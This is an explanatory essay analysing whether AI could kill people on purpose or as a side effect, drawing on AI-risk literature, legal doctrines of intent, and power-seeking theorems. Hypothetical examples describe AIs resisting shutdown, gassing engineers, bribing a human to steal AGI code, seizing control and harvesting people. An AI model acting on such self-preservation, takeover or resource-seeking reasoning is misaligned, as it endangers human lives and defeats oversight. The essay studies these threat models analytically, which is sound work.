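# Would AI kill people on purpose or as a side effect? Scenarios of mass death and human extinction

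## What is the disagreement about?

Artificial intelligence (AI) might kill a large part of humanity, or all of it. Computer scientists, philosophers and security analysts have argued about this for more than twenty years, and hundreds of AI researchers have signed a public statement that ranks the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. People who agree that the risk deserves attention disagree about how the deaths would happen. The most common account since the early 2000s is that people would die as a side effect, because a very capable machine pursuing a goal unrelated to humans would use up or wreck what they need to live. Other writers expect deliberate killing, either by an AI that finds people in its way or by people who use AI as a weapon. Others think that humanity could dwindle through many separate choices, without anyone deciding on that result.

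The disagreement is partly about facts, such as how much an AI would gain by killing people, and partly about words. Two people can imagine the same events and disagree about whether to call them an accident. Even "catastrophe" can mean at least four different things.

### Four outcomes

Mass death means that a large share of humanity dies but some people survive, while human extinction means that no one does. In *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?* (Scientific American, 2025), Michael Vermeer, a physical scientist at RAND, an American research organisation that works on national security, writes that a pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would leave more than 800,000 alive. He thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. Evidence that AI could set off a terrible pandemic is therefore evidence that it could cause mass death. Extinction would require something more, because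 the survivors would include communities that cut themselves off as soon as they heard about the pandemic.

Slow population decline happens mainly because people have fewer children. If every generation were half the size of the one before, eight billion people would become fewer than eight million after ten generations, and nobody would have to die early. This decline could end in extinction, but it would take centuries, and people would have most of that time to notice and change course.

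Disempowerment means that humans survive but permanently lose control over their future. They might live comfortably or poorly, under arrangements they can no longer change. How bad this is compared with extinction depends on what one cares about, so a warning should say which outcome it predicts. *But why would the AI kill us?* is an essay by Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian non-profit that studies AI risk. In the comments, Soares said he had thought little about whether some humans might survive, perhaps on a spare asteroid or in a zoo run by aliens, because he cares mostly about what happens to the universe at large. A commenter objected that most people care far more about whether they and their families will die than about who ends up with the galaxies, and that predicting near-certain death would mislead them if a small, confined human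 future were more likely. Soares denied that he was misleading anyone, since he thinks that kind of survival is improbable.

Forecasts should also distinguish mass death from extinction. Another commenter on the essay gave one probability that an AI which had seized power would kill more than 99% of people, and a separate probability that it would then kill the rest, who could number up to about 80 million.

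### Misalignment, superintelligence and takeover

A misaligned AI is one whose goals go against what its developers intended. In an example from LessWrong Wiki's *Paperclip maximizer*, developers want an AI to make people happy, and give it the goal of increasing the number of smiles because smiles usually accompany happiness. A powerful enough system could meet that goal by reconfiguring human faces. The system would be working properly, but the goal it was given differs from the one its developers had in mind.

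The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2003) gave an early definition of superintelligence as any intellect that far outperforms the best human brains in practically every field, including science, general wisdom and social skills. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. A large corporation does not qualify either. It can do things that no single employee could, but Bostrom does not regard it as integrated enough to count as one intellect, and in many fields it does worse than one person. The breadth of the definition matters for arguments about mass death because an AI that excelled only at mathematics would pose a different problem from one that could also run factories, design weapons and talk people into helping it.

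An instrumental goal is something that an agent pursues because it helps with another goal. A student who wants to become a surgeon also wants a place at medical school, and would lose interest in the place if she gave up on surgery. In an example from the LessWrong Wiki, an AI whose only aim is to settle the Riemann Hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, might try to convert all available matter into computers because more computers would improve its chances, even though its developers never asked for that. The AI researcher Steve Omohundro argued in 2008 that very different final goals would lead capable systems toward the same few instrumental ones, such as staying in operation and acquiring resources. Later writers call this instrumental convergence. They use it to predict some of an AI's behaviour without knowing its final goal, though the prediction assumes that the system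 plans ahead and pursues its goals consistently.

In an AI takeover, misaligned AIs seize effectively all power from humans. For example, AIs that already operate a country's power stations, factories and weapons might one day stop taking orders and prevent anyone from switching them off. Every complete and lasting takeover disempowers humanity, but it need not kill anyone. Bostrom writes that an unrivalled superintelligence could deal with opposition by killing all other agents, but also by persuading them to change their behaviour or by blocking their attempts to interfere. Most of the disagreement is about whether a takeover would also kill people.

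### Indifference and malice

Specialists have argued for two decades that AI could be dangerous without wishing anyone harm. They have been trying to replace the popular picture of dangerous AI, which comes from films such as *The Terminator*, where a military computer turns on its makers and sends armed robots to hunt them down.

In the best-known illustration, from the 2003 paper, Bostrom imagined a superintelligence whose sole goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. He used it to show that an artificial mind need not have humanlike motives, since great intelligence does not rule out a trivial goal. He also used it to show what might happen if well-meaning programmers made a serious mistake in designing the goal. The machine would turn the whole Earth, and then growing portions of space, into paperclip factories. Bostrom did not say that everyone dies, but the reader can infer it,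 because nobody could farm or breathe on a planet that consists of factories.

The encyclopedia entry *Paperclip maximizer* (2022) points out that paperclips carry little emotional weight, unlike curing cancer or winning wars, so the reader cannot blame the disaster on a sinister or controversial aim. It describes the destruction of humanity as a side effect of the AI consuming resources that people need. That is a fair reading of the factories in the original story, but Bostrom also wrote that the machine would "resist with all its might any attempt to alter this goal". People who saw the factories spreading would presumably make such an attempt. The original therefore allows for deliberate conflict with people as well as accidental harm, though most retellings include only the accidental harm.

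The most frequently quoted sentence comes from MIRI co-founder Eliezer Yudkowsky. In *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* (2006), a draft chapter for *Global Catastrophic Risks* (Oxford University Press, 2008), he wrote that the AI neither hates you nor loves you; in the wording that Soares repeats, "you are made of atoms which it can use for something else". Taken literally, the line applies to an AI with manufacturing advanced enough to take matter apart and rebuild it at will. A less capable AI would have little use for anyone's atoms, though it might still use the land, water or energy that people live on.

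In much of the chapter, Yudkowsky warns against anthropomorphism, the habit of expecting human traits in things that are not human. He cites Agent Smith in *The Matrix*, supposedly a computer program, whose face shows ordinary human disgust when he talks about humanity. He also drew on a 1996 experiment by the psychologists Barrett and Keil. Their subjects said that God can attend to many things at once, but when they retold stories about God, they described him as doing one thing at a time. Another group heard the same stories about an imaginary supercomputer called Uncomp and made the same mistake, though less often. Yudkowsky concluded that people who sincerely believe an AI is unlike a human will still picture it as one. On this view, audiences imagine that an AI hates humanity because they project human emotions onto it.

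The chapter also suggests that the builders of a catastrophic AI need not be malicious. Yudkowsky observed that few people would press a button that they knew would cause a global catastrophe. He worried that they would press one while confidently believing that it does something else. This claim is separate from the one about the AI, because a company could build a dangerous system by mistake and the system could then kill people deliberately. Calling an AI catastrophe "accidental" could therefore refer to the builders' intentions or to the AI's.

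Bostrom developed the argument at length in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*, which brought it to many more readers. The paperclips had been an illustration, but in the book he gave premises that a critic could reject one by one. He argued, roughly, that the first superintelligence could be powerful enough to shape the whole future and that its final goals could be nothing like human ones. It would probably have instrumental reasons to acquire resources without any natural stopping point. Humans are made of usable matter and depend on much more of it nearby, so they could quickly become extinct.

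The physicist Stephen Hawking gave a short, popular statement of the side-effect view in October 2015, in a public question-and-answer session on Reddit reproduced in *Hawking Reddit AMA on AI* (Tegmark, 2015). A computer science teacher had complained about having what he called "The Terminator Conversation" with his classes. He thought AI was dangerous in the same way as any complicated software, because it behaves unpredictably in unusual cases. Hawking agreed that the media misrepresent the concern and said, "The real risk with AI isn't malice but competence." He gave the example of someone in charge of a hydroelectric project who doesn't hate ants but will still flood an anthill if it is in the area to be flooded.

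Hawking presented his ant comparison as agreement with the teacher, but they were describing different dangers. The teacher meant software that does something nobody expected. Hawking's engineer may know that the ants will drown, and floods the valley anyway because the dam is worth more to him. The comparison is also limited because humans, unlike ants, could do the equivalent of sabotaging the dam or building a rival one.

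By 2016 the claim was close to doctrine. Eden (2016) concluded in *The Singularity Controversy*, a report for policymakers from a London think tank called the Sapience Project, that the risks of AI arise from indifference and not from malevolence. Eden wrote that nearly all scientifically and philosophically informed accounts reject the robot uprising, and that the spontaneous appearance of hostile AIs is "highly implausible". In the same year the economist Bryan Caplan published an exchange in which Yudkowsky combined the paperclip maximiser with the line about atoms. The maximiser does not hate you, Yudkowsky wrote, but it could make paperclips out of your atoms, so leaving you alive would mean fewer paperclips (quoted in Caplan 2016). Caplan, who was arguing against Yudkowsky, readily agreed that AIs are not automatically nice. The journalist Tom Chivers later took the title of his book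 *The AI Does Not Hate You* from the line about atoms.

This history is good evidence of what specialists believed, but it does not settle whether they were right. Their argument gives a strong reason not to assume that an AI would hate people, but it does not rule out an AI killing them on purpose for some other reason. Soares, who defends the indifference view, offers one such reason himself: humans who have built one superintelligence could build another, and the first might kill them to prevent it. Such an AI would be as indifferent to human welfare as the paperclip maximiser, but it would be killing people deliberately, because its plan would require their deaths. Showing that an AI would be indifferent rather than malicious therefore does not settle whether it would kill people deliberately or incidentally.

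### Two dissenting views

Some people who have studied the risk reject the by-product account. Vermeer and two RAND colleagues tried to work out how AI could exterminate humanity. He concluded that none of their scenarios could happen by accident and that an AI would need to have extinction as an objective. Paul Christiano, who researches AI alignment (the effort to give AI systems the goals their developers intend), replied to *But why would the AI kill us?* that AIs would be more likely to kill people during a conflict, with humans or with one another, than because they wanted the resources and did not care about people.

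These objections are separate arguments rather than a single rival theory. Vermeer writes about extinction in the strict sense, and his conclusion allows that an AI could kill billions unintentionally. Christiano writes about what follows a takeover, and he puts the chance of billions of deaths at about 50%. An AI at war with another AI might also kill people without targeting them, if it stripped the land of resources in order to win. So the question has to be asked separately for each way people might die and for each of the four outcomes. Would an AI, or a person using one, need the deaths for a plan to succeed, or would they be a side effect of a plan that would have worked just as well if everyone had lived?

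## What makes a killing by AI deliberate or incidental?

Killings by AI are better sorted into five cases than into deliberate and accidental ones, because the two-way division groups very different events together. For example, one AI might knowingly starve a country, and another might poison one through a miscalculation. Neither needs anyone to die, but a warning might stop the second and would make no difference to the first. We can illustrate most of the five cases by imagining an AI that runs a country's electricity supply and whose goal is to generate as much power as it can.

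### Five cases and a test

An agent kills as an end when it wants people dead for no further purpose. The electricity AI would do this only if someone, perhaps a terrorist group, had replaced its goal with one of killing people. Killing as a means requires no such goal. Suppose engineers are about to switch the AI off, and it fills their control room with poison gas. It would have ignored the engineers if they had no access to the switch, but its plan to stay on works because they die.

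The AI might also cover the country's farmland with solar panels, expecting millions of people to starve. Those deaths would be a foreseen side effect. If it chose a new coolant for its power stations and the coolant unexpectedly destroyed crops, the resulting deaths would be an unforeseen side effect. The structural pathway involves no single planner. Thousands of electricity companies, each with its own AI, might buy a little farmland every year and together cause a famine that no single purchase would cause and no buyer chose.

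Killing people is a means if the AI's plan would fail were they to survive, and a side effect if the plan would still succeed. Engineers who survived the gas attack would switch the AI off and the plan would fail, so killing them is a means. The solar panels would generate just as much electricity if the starving farmers somehow survived, so their deaths are a side effect.

A single attack can kill some people deliberately and others incidentally. An AI might release a pathogen to kill the soldiers guarding its off switch, knowing that the disease will spread around the world. It would kill the soldiers as a means and the other victims as a side effect, even though the other victims would outnumber the soldiers by thousands to one.

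The line between foreseen and unforeseen side effects is less clear because foresight comes in degrees. The AI might put the chance of a famine at 5% or at 60% and build the panels either way. Courts have debated for decades how much foresight makes a killing intentional.

### Double effect and oblique intent

Since the Middle Ages, philosophers have used the difference between a means and a side effect mainly to decide what people may do. The doctrine of double effect, usually traced to Thomas Aquinas's discussion of self-defence, holds that it can be permissible to cause harm as a side effect of pursuing something good, even where it would be wrong to cause the same harm as a means. In a standard example, one pilot bombs an arms factory knowing that children next door will die, while another bombs the children to break the enemy's morale. If the children survived, only the second raid would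 have failed. Defenders of the doctrine condemn the second pilot, and they excuse the first only if the good he does is important enough to justify the deaths. They would not excuse an AI that starved a country to get electricity, so calling the deaths a side effect does not make them any more acceptable.

Lawyers also have to deal with defendants who try to escape punishment by describing a death as a side effect. *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (Ashton, 2021) surveys how English and American law handles this, in order to write definitions that would also fit machines. Means are the easy case, because the law treats them like ends. In an English case from 1960, the court found that a man who bribed a mayor had intended to corrupt a public official, although his final aim was to expose corruption.

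Lawyers apply the idea of oblique intent to side effects. Ashton takes his main example from the Law Commission, which advises on law reform in England and Wales. Someone plants a bomb on an aircraft to collect the insurance. He does not want to kill the passengers, but knows they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. A court can treat him as having intended their deaths.

The House of Lords' decision in *Regina v. Woollin* (1998) is the leading English authority on how certain the defendant must be. Woollin lost his temper and threw his three-month-old son onto a hard surface, fracturing the baby's skull and killing him. The prosecution accepted that he had not wanted to cause serious injury. The trial judge told the jury that they could convict him of murder if he had realised there was a "substantial risk" of serious injury, and they did. The Lords replaced the conviction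 with manslaughter. They held that where a defendant did not set out to kill or seriously injure anyone, a jury may find the intention needed for murder only if death or serious injury was a virtual certainty and the defendant knew it.

Lawyers still disagree about whether such foresight is intention or only evidence of it. Lord Steyn, who gave the main judgment, said that under the test "a result foreseen as virtually certain is an intended result". Five years later, however, the Court of Appeal held that a jury may find intention from foresight of a virtual certainty but does not have to, according to PastPaperHero's *R v Matthews and Alleyne [2003] EWCA Crim 192*, a summary for law students.

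The Model Penal Code, which many American states have adopted at least in part, avoids some of this difficulty by distinguishing between acting purposely and acting knowingly. A person acts purposely if he consciously aims to cause a result, and knowingly if he is practically certain that his conduct will cause it. The electricity AI would kill its engineers purposely and the farmers knowingly.

This standard leaves out people who only risk killing others. Lord Steyn conceded that a terrorist whose bomb kills a member of the bomb disposal team might not be guilty of murder, because the death was not virtually certain. He thought manslaughter, which can carry a life sentence, was an adequate alternative. An AI that ran an experiment with a one in five chance of poisoning the atmosphere would be in the terrorist's position. It would have foreseen that people might die without expecting them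 to, which lawyers would call recklessness.

### Intention as a formula

To judge intent, a jury has to work out what was in a defendant's mind, and it is not obvious what that would mean for a machine. *The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) proposes a definition that refers only to choices and their value to the agent. Roughly, an agent intends an outcome of its action if some other action would be just as good for the agent were that outcome guaranteed. Suppose Alice waters her plants, but wouldn't if they were certain to grow anyway. By this definition, she intends them to grow.

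The formal version compares two policies, meaning rules for choosing actions. Call the policy that the agent followed π and an available alternative π′. Let Y be a set of outcomes, and let EU be expected utility, the average value of the results as the agent itself sees them. The agent intended the outcomes in Y if

EU(π) ≤ EU(π′, with Y turning out as it would have under π)

and if no smaller set of outcomes taken from Y would satisfy the inequality. The second condition keeps irrelevant side effects from slipping in alongside the real reasons. The full definition also allows for chance, so that an agent can intend an outcome in some circumstances and not in others.

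Ashton's companion paper, *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent* (2021), supplies most of the numbers for the aircraft bomber example. The bomber owns the plane and can either plant the bomb or go shopping. The insurance money is worth 100 to him and the shopping trip 1. The paper doesn't specify how much he dislikes the passengers' deaths, so suppose it is 10. Planting the bomb is then worth 100 − 10 = 90. The table shows what shopping would be worth to him if various results of the bombing were guaranteed.

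| Guaranteed while he goes shopping | Value to him | At least 90? |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No |
| The insurance money | 100 + 1 = 101 | Yes |
| The explosion, which brings the money and the deaths | 100 + 1 − 10 = 91 | Yes |
| The deaths, without the explosion or the money | 1 − 10 = −9 | No |

Under Ward and colleagues' definition, the plane's owner intended to get the insurance money and intended the explosion as a means of getting it, but did not intend the deaths. Ward and colleagues accept this kind of result because they set out to capture only direct intent. The calculation requires some odd assumptions, as Ashton observes of a similar definition, because it credits the owner with insurance money for a plane that never blew up.

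This test gives the expected results for the electricity AI. Suppose staying switched on is worth 100 to the AI and carrying out the gas attack subtracts 1, so attacking is worth 99. If it does nothing, the engineers switch it off and it gets 0. If the engineers were guaranteed to die anyway, it would get 100 by doing nothing, which is better than attacking, so it intended their deaths. Now suppose panels on farmland are worth 100 and panels in the desert are worth 40. Even if the farmers were guaranteed to die anyway, the desert would still be worth 40 and the AI would still choose the farmland, so it did not intend the famine.

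The formula also handles mixed motives. An AI might attack people both to take their land, worth 60 to it, and to end the threat of sabotage, worth another 60. If attacking also loses it 10, the attack is worth 110. The simple survival test gives no clear answer here, because if the people survived, the AI could still take the land and the plan would half succeed. Under the formula, not attacking would be worth 60 if either the land or the deaths were guaranteed, which is less than 110, and 120 if both were. The AI therefore intended both, and the killing was deliberate even though the AI also wanted the land. An AI that mostly wants resources could easily be in this position if people were able to resist.

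Ward and colleagues also offer a version for observers who cannot see an AI's goals. The observer guarantees an outcome and checks whether the AI's behaviour changes. They applied it to an AI that earlier researchers had trained on CoinRun, a video game in which the player collects a coin at the end of each level. When those researchers put the coin directly in front of the AI, it still headed for the end of the level, so it had not intended to get the coin. Ward and colleagues also told GPT-4, a language model released in 2023, to make a user say "banana". It tried to steer the conversation that way until the user mentioned a banana unprompted.

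Another of their tests shows how the method can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive into English, but refused when the user named the explosive and said he already knew how to make it. Taken at face value, this means that GPT-4 had intended to teach him. Ward and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 might instead not have recognised what the instructions were for until the user named the explosive. Or the name might have led it to put being harmless ahead of being helpful. The method requires the observer to know how the AI understands the situation, which is often what the observer is trying to find out. This would be a serious problem when testing for an intention to kill, because researchers would have to use simulated victims and the AI might realise that nobody was in danger.

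Ashton's companion paper adds a formula for the deaths on the plane. An agent that intends one result obliquely intends a side effect if either of these probabilities exceeds a chosen threshold C, such as 0.95:

P(side effect, given the action) > C

P(side effect, given the action and the intended result) > C

The second line covers acts that are unlikely to succeed. Suppose the bomb has only a 1.5% chance of exploding. The passengers will probably be fine, so the first line does not apply. But they are certain to die if the owner gets what he wants, so the second line applies. An AI that attempted a takeover with a 2% chance of success, knowing that success would kill everyone, would likewise obliquely intend the deaths. To apply the second line, a court would have to know what result the AI was aiming at, whereas the first requires only proof that the AI intended some result other than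 the deaths.

### Whose intent?

The definitions so far take the agent as given. Two taxonomies of AI risk also specify who the agent is, but they differ on who that is.

*A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence* (2025), by AI researcher Andrew Critch and mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, classifies ways in which AI could lead to the killing of all or almost all humans. Critch and Tsimerman first ask whether the killing was intended, and if so, whether by a state, another institution, individuals or an AI. A scenario that fits several categories goes into the earliest in that order, so the AI category contains only cases where no human intended to kill. They exclude extinction through falling birth rates because nobody is killed.

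Critch and Tsimerman count all the deaths as intentional if someone intended to kill at least one person and the other deaths followed from that. They compare this to the legal doctrine of transferred intent, under which a man who shoots at one person and kills another is still a murderer. In their story about states, governments program huge fleets of drones to retaliate whenever a rival crosses a border, and each response provokes a bigger one until almost everyone is dead. No government in the story wanted that outcome or had a plan that needed it, and by the survival test most of the deaths are side effects of a war, but Critch and Tsimerman classify all of them as intentional. Their rule makes sense for deciding who started the killing, but their four intentional categories should not be read as four ways in which someone might try to exterminate humanity.

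*TASRA* (Critch and Russell, 2023), a taxonomy and analysis of societal-scale risks from AI, sorts large harms of every kind, including extinction, by the role of the people who build the technology. Type 1, diffusion of responsibility, covers harms for which no single group is mainly accountable. The paper's example is the "flash crash" of 2010, when trading algorithms from many companies interacted and wiped more than a trillion dollars off the US stock market in minutes. This type is closest to the structural pathway, and the paper extends it to a whole economy of automated companies that could slowly use up what humans need.

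Their other five types have identifiable creators. In Type 2 the creators do not expect their system to affect society much, and in Type 3 they expect a large effect but no substantial risk. In Type 4, "willful indifference", they expect harm but go ahead for the sake of something else, such as profit or influence. Type 5 covers criminals who use AI to hurt people, and Type 6 covers states that do so.

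To illustrate Type 4, "willful indifference", Critch and Russell invented a company whose automated testing system finds that it can attract users by getting them to create problems for one another that only the company's tools can solve. Some employees complain, but the company keeps putting off any change to a profitable strategy. An outside auditor cannot make sense of the system and finds no fault, so the company carries on. The harm is a side effect that people at the company foresee. The label refers to those people's indifference, which is easy to confuse with the indifference of the paperclip maximiser itself. If well-meaning engineers built the electricity AI, expected no serious danger, and then died in its gas attack, Critch and Russell would call that "worse than expected", their Type 3, although the AI killed them on purpose.

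### Harvesting people for materials

Critch and Tsimerman's story of intentional killing by AI is a hard case for all these definitions. In the story, companies start selling artificial general intelligence (AGI), which Critch and Tsimerman define as AI that outperforms humans in all areas of essential economic work. A strong social taboo confines AGIs to special facilities, where they run companies through human employees who mostly carry out instructions. Narrower AIs face fewer restrictions because most people think they have no goals of their own. But many have learned to imitate humans and picked up something like a human desire to survive.

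One of these narrower AIs works for a social media company. It realises people might switch it off and decides it needs more skills. It sends a robot with a bag of cash to an employee of an AGI company. The employee, both tempted and frightened, hands over a copy of the AGI's code. The two systems take control of the internet and many of the world's robots. A large minority of people accept them as a government, and a global war with everyone else kills a large portion of humanity. The survivors live pleasantly, and many fall in love with AIs whose job is to keep them calm. Meanwhile, the AGIs build a robot economy that does not need human workers. When that economy is ready, they begin harvesting all living things, including humans, as fuel and building material for new AI systems.

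Soares describes much the same ending, an AI taking people apart for their atoms, as the result of indifference. Critch and Tsimerman call it intentional omnicide but do not say which part of the story makes it intentional. The war involved intentional killing, but the survivors lived on in comfort, so it is hard to attribute the harvest to the same intent. They seem to regard harvesting people as intentional killing in itself. In their story of unintentional omnicide, by contrast, people starve because machines have put solar panels on the farmland.

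The survival test gives two answers, depending on what "survive" means. The plan does slightly worse if people keep their bodies, because the AGIs get a little less carbon, but it succeeds completely if people somehow live on after the AGIs have taken the carbon. The philosopher Philippa Foot discussed this difficulty in 1967. She imagined cave explorers with a stick of dynamite, trapped by rising water behind a fat man who is stuck in the exit. She thought it would be ridiculous for them to say that they meant only to blow him to pieces and that his death was a side effect. Philosophers call this the problem of closeness and have not agreed on a solution.

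The problem remains under Ward and colleagues' formula, because someone still has to choose the list of possible outcomes. Suppose that harvesting everything is worth 100 to the AGIs and harvesting everything except people is worth 99. If "the AGIs obtain the carbon in human bodies" and "people die" are listed as separate outcomes, the AGIs intend the first but not the second. Sparing people would be worth 100 if the AGIs were guaranteed to get the carbon anyway, but still only 99 if people were guaranteed to die anyway. If the only outcome on the list is "people are harvested", the AGIs intend that. The right list is the one the AGIs use, since the definition depends on the agent's own picture of the world. An AGI that planned in tonnes of biomass might not list people separately.

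The deaths count more clearly as intended under Ashton's definitions. He counts a result as directly intended if the agent's action causes it and some other intended result cannot happen without it. The AGIs cannot turn people into building material without killing them, so on a literal reading they directly intend the deaths. Even if that reading is too strict, the AGIs obliquely intend the deaths, because they are certain to follow. An English jury applying the test from Woollin could find intention for the same reason, but it could also find intention if a single AI put solar panels on all the farmland and knew that everyone would starve. The legal test therefore does not support the line that Critch and Tsimerman draw between harvesting people for material and starving them.

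The harvest's type under Critch and Russell's scheme depends on the companies in the story: an AGI developer, a social media company and a robotics company that supplied the first robots as a publicity stunt. If none of them is mainly accountable, the harvest is Type 1. If one of them is, the harvest could be Type 3 or Type 4, depending on whether that company foresaw the danger.

The harvest fits best as a foreseen side effect, because the AGIs want carbon and would leave people alone if they could get enough of it more easily elsewhere. But if the AGIs and their supporters killed their opponents in the earlier war to end the resistance, they killed them as a means. One story can therefore contain both kinds of killing, and a single label hides this.

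The choice of label affects any count of scenarios. The AI Risk Repository database, for example, codes published risks as intentional or unintentional, and its totals depend partly on where the coders put cases like this one. The label could also matter in court. An AI is not a legal person and cannot commit a crime, but Ashton argues that a clear definition of intent for algorithms would make it harder for owners to claim they didn't know what the algorithm was trying to do.

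The difference between a means and a side effect is much more informative for predicting what an AI would do next than the legal label, which is of little use. An AI that kills people because they threaten it has a reason to look for survivors, since a few of them might rebuild and threaten it again. An AI that harvests people for carbon has a reason to dig up a bunker only if the people and supplies inside are worth more to it than the effort of digging. With the same technology, the first AI would be more likely to cause extinction. The second might stop at mass death, unless it also wrecked the air, water or climate that the people in the bunker would eventually need.

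## Why would an indifferent AI kill people for resources?

An indifferent AI could kill people by taking the resources they need to live. Harvesting people for their carbon would be an extreme case. Suppose an AI's only goal is to run as many calculations as possible. More energy would let it run more of them, more matter would let it build more computers, and building them sooner would give it longer to use them. People depend on the same planet for farmland, air, sunlight and a tolerable climate. An AI that gave their lives no weight would have no reason to leave those things alone, so it would use them up, and people would die as a side effect that the AI foresaw but did not need.

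The argument assumes that more resources would help achieve most goals, that a capable AI would pursue them on a scale people could not survive, and that it would not care about people at all. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares assumes this indifference and considers only what would follow from it. There is a separate dispute over whether an AI might care about people a little, and how few resources it would have to give up to spare them.

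### From almost any goal to more resources

In 2008, Omohundro argued that unless its designers took special care, a chess-playing robot would resist attempts to switch it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and gather resources without regard for anyone's safety, because all of this would help it play chess. He reasoned that every computation and physical action takes space, time, matter and energy, so an agent with more of these can do more of almost anything.

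Bostrom later called the idea behind his paperclip story the orthogonality thesis, which is the claim that any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. If he is right, people cannot rely on a very intelligent AI to work out for itself that human lives matter.

Soares argues that an indifferent AI would have a reason to hurry, because the universe is expanding and distant galaxies are constantly moving out of reach of anything leaving Earth. An AI that wanted as many galaxies as possible would lose some by starting late, so even a small boost from burning the forests might be worth having. He also doubts that trade would protect people. In his view, humans keep cows partly because nobody yet knows how to turn a cow's parts into something more useful. Similarly, once an AI could rearrange a person's atoms into a better trading partner, it would gain more by doing that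 than by trading with the person.

These reasons are strongest for goals that have no finishing point. In *Instrumental Divergence*, the philosopher Gallow imagines an AI whose only goal is to deliver a quart of milk from the grocery store as soon as possible. Hoarding resources would just delay the delivery. An AI with a limited goal might still keep acquiring resources, though. Bostrom argues that an AI with the goal of making exactly a million paperclips could never be completely certain that it had counted correctly, so it might go on building sensors and computers forever to check. It would do this only if it were willing to spend any amount of effort on any gain in certainty, however small.

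### What the power-seeking theorems prove

Alexander Turner, then a doctoral student at Oregon State University, wanted to replace these intuitions with mathematics. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) uses a standard model called a Markov decision process, in which an agent moves between a finite number of states and collects a reward that depends on its current state. A reward function, which lists the reward for every state, represents the agent's goal. Turner and his co-authors ask which moves would be best under most reward functions.

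For example, suppose an agent can either shut itself down for good or enter one of two rooms and stay there. The three outcomes are worth 1, 2 and 3, but we don't know which is worth what. There are six ways to assign the values, and shutdown is worth 3 in only two of them. In the other four, the agent does best by staying on, even though nobody gave it a desire to survive. Staying on is usually better because it lets the agent choose between two outcomes, while shutdown leads to only one.

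Turner and colleagues define the power of a state as, roughly, how well an agent starting there could do on average across many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V\*(s, γ) − R(s)]

Here s is the state, R(s) is the reward for being in it, and V\* is the total reward the agent would collect from then on if it acted perfectly. The discount rate γ, between 0 and 1, sets how much future rewards count, and E is the average over reward functions. Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the current state. The fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If every state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, being shut down has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. If the agent can stay in a state or move freely to one other, that state has a power of 2/3, the average of the better of two draws.

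"Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power" proves that if one state's options include a copy of another's, the first state has at least as much power under most reward functions. "Most" means that, across every possible way to shuffle the rewards among the states, at least as many shuffles favour the first state as favour the second. Under further conditions, moving toward the larger set of options is also the best action for most reward functions. Agents that maximise their long-run average reward therefore tend to avoid shutdown. In Pac-Man, for example, most reward functions favour keeping Pac-Man alive, although most of them are very different from the game's scoring system.

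The paper's assumptions are demanding. The agent must act perfectly in an environment it can fully observe, while real systems have incomplete information about their surroundings and make mistakes. The environment must also have enough symmetry for one set of options to match part of another. Even when these assumptions hold, the best action doesn't always lead to more power. In one of the paper's examples, a move that leads to a state with power 3/4 instead of 2/3 is the best move only a third of the time.

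The theorems' most important limit for the resource argument is that they are about keeping options open and do not represent land, energy or people separately. Turner and colleagues conjecture, but do not prove, that optimal agents would tend to accumulate resources at the expense of others. They also say that they don't yet understand when seeking power in their sense would disempower anyone else, and that they have not proved that superintelligent AI would seek power.

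Turner's doctoral thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), removed one of these restrictions by extending the results to many imperfect ways of making decisions, as long as someone can redirect them toward different goals. It also showed that the tendency gets stronger as more power is at stake. In the introduction, Turner put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity within fifty years at about 70% unless the field changed course. That figure is his own judgement and does not follow from the theorems.

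### Does a useful goal lead to a catastrophe?

Gallow's main objection is that something can be valuable to have without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help him achieve his aims, but he doesn't try to become one because it would take too much time and he would probably fail. To predict what an AI would do, we need to know how much effort and risk pursuing resources would involve and what else the AI could be doing.

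Gallow tests the idea on an imaginary superintelligence called Sia, whose desires are a random sample from all possible desires. This assumption is generous to Bostrom, since developers would presumably train Sia to want something in particular. Gallow finds that a rational Sia would be more likely than chance to make choices that leave less to luck, preserve her current desires, or give her more choices later. He finds no general bias toward acquiring resources. He doubts that greater intelligence would reduce the downsides of acquiring resources enough to change this, because a downside is whatever an agent doesn't want, and we know nothing about what Sia wants.

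That last point is less convincing for the AI that Soares has in mind. Soares asks whether the living world contains more energy than the AI would use to collect it. Better technology would reduce the amount it needs to use, whatever it wanted to do with the energy it collected.

Another philosopher, Thorstad (2026), asks in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* how far an AI would go to gain power. He notes that money would help him with many of his goals, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. A warning about catastrophe therefore has to show that many AIs would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity, not just that they would find power useful. Thorstad calls the stronger claim Catastrophic Goal Pursuit and thinks that neither the informal arguments nor the theorems establish it.

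Thorstad challenges the theorems by proposing to replace the shutdown state with a place called Dreamland, which contains a vast number of harmless states, such as counting sheep. An agent that enters can never leave. By Turner and colleagues' method of counting, most reward functions would favour Dreamland over the rest of the world, so engineers could make AIs safe by telling them about it. One could reply that a sensible agent would notice that all the sheep-counting states are much the same. Thorstad finds this reply attractive, but it undermines the original result, because it means that the number of states is a poor guide to what an agent would do.

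He also objects to treating every way of shuffling an agent's values as a real possibility. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. Swapping the numbers would make him a robber, but that doesn't mean he was lucky to turn out honest, because his upbringing didn't assign his values at random. Developers don't assign an AI's values at random either.

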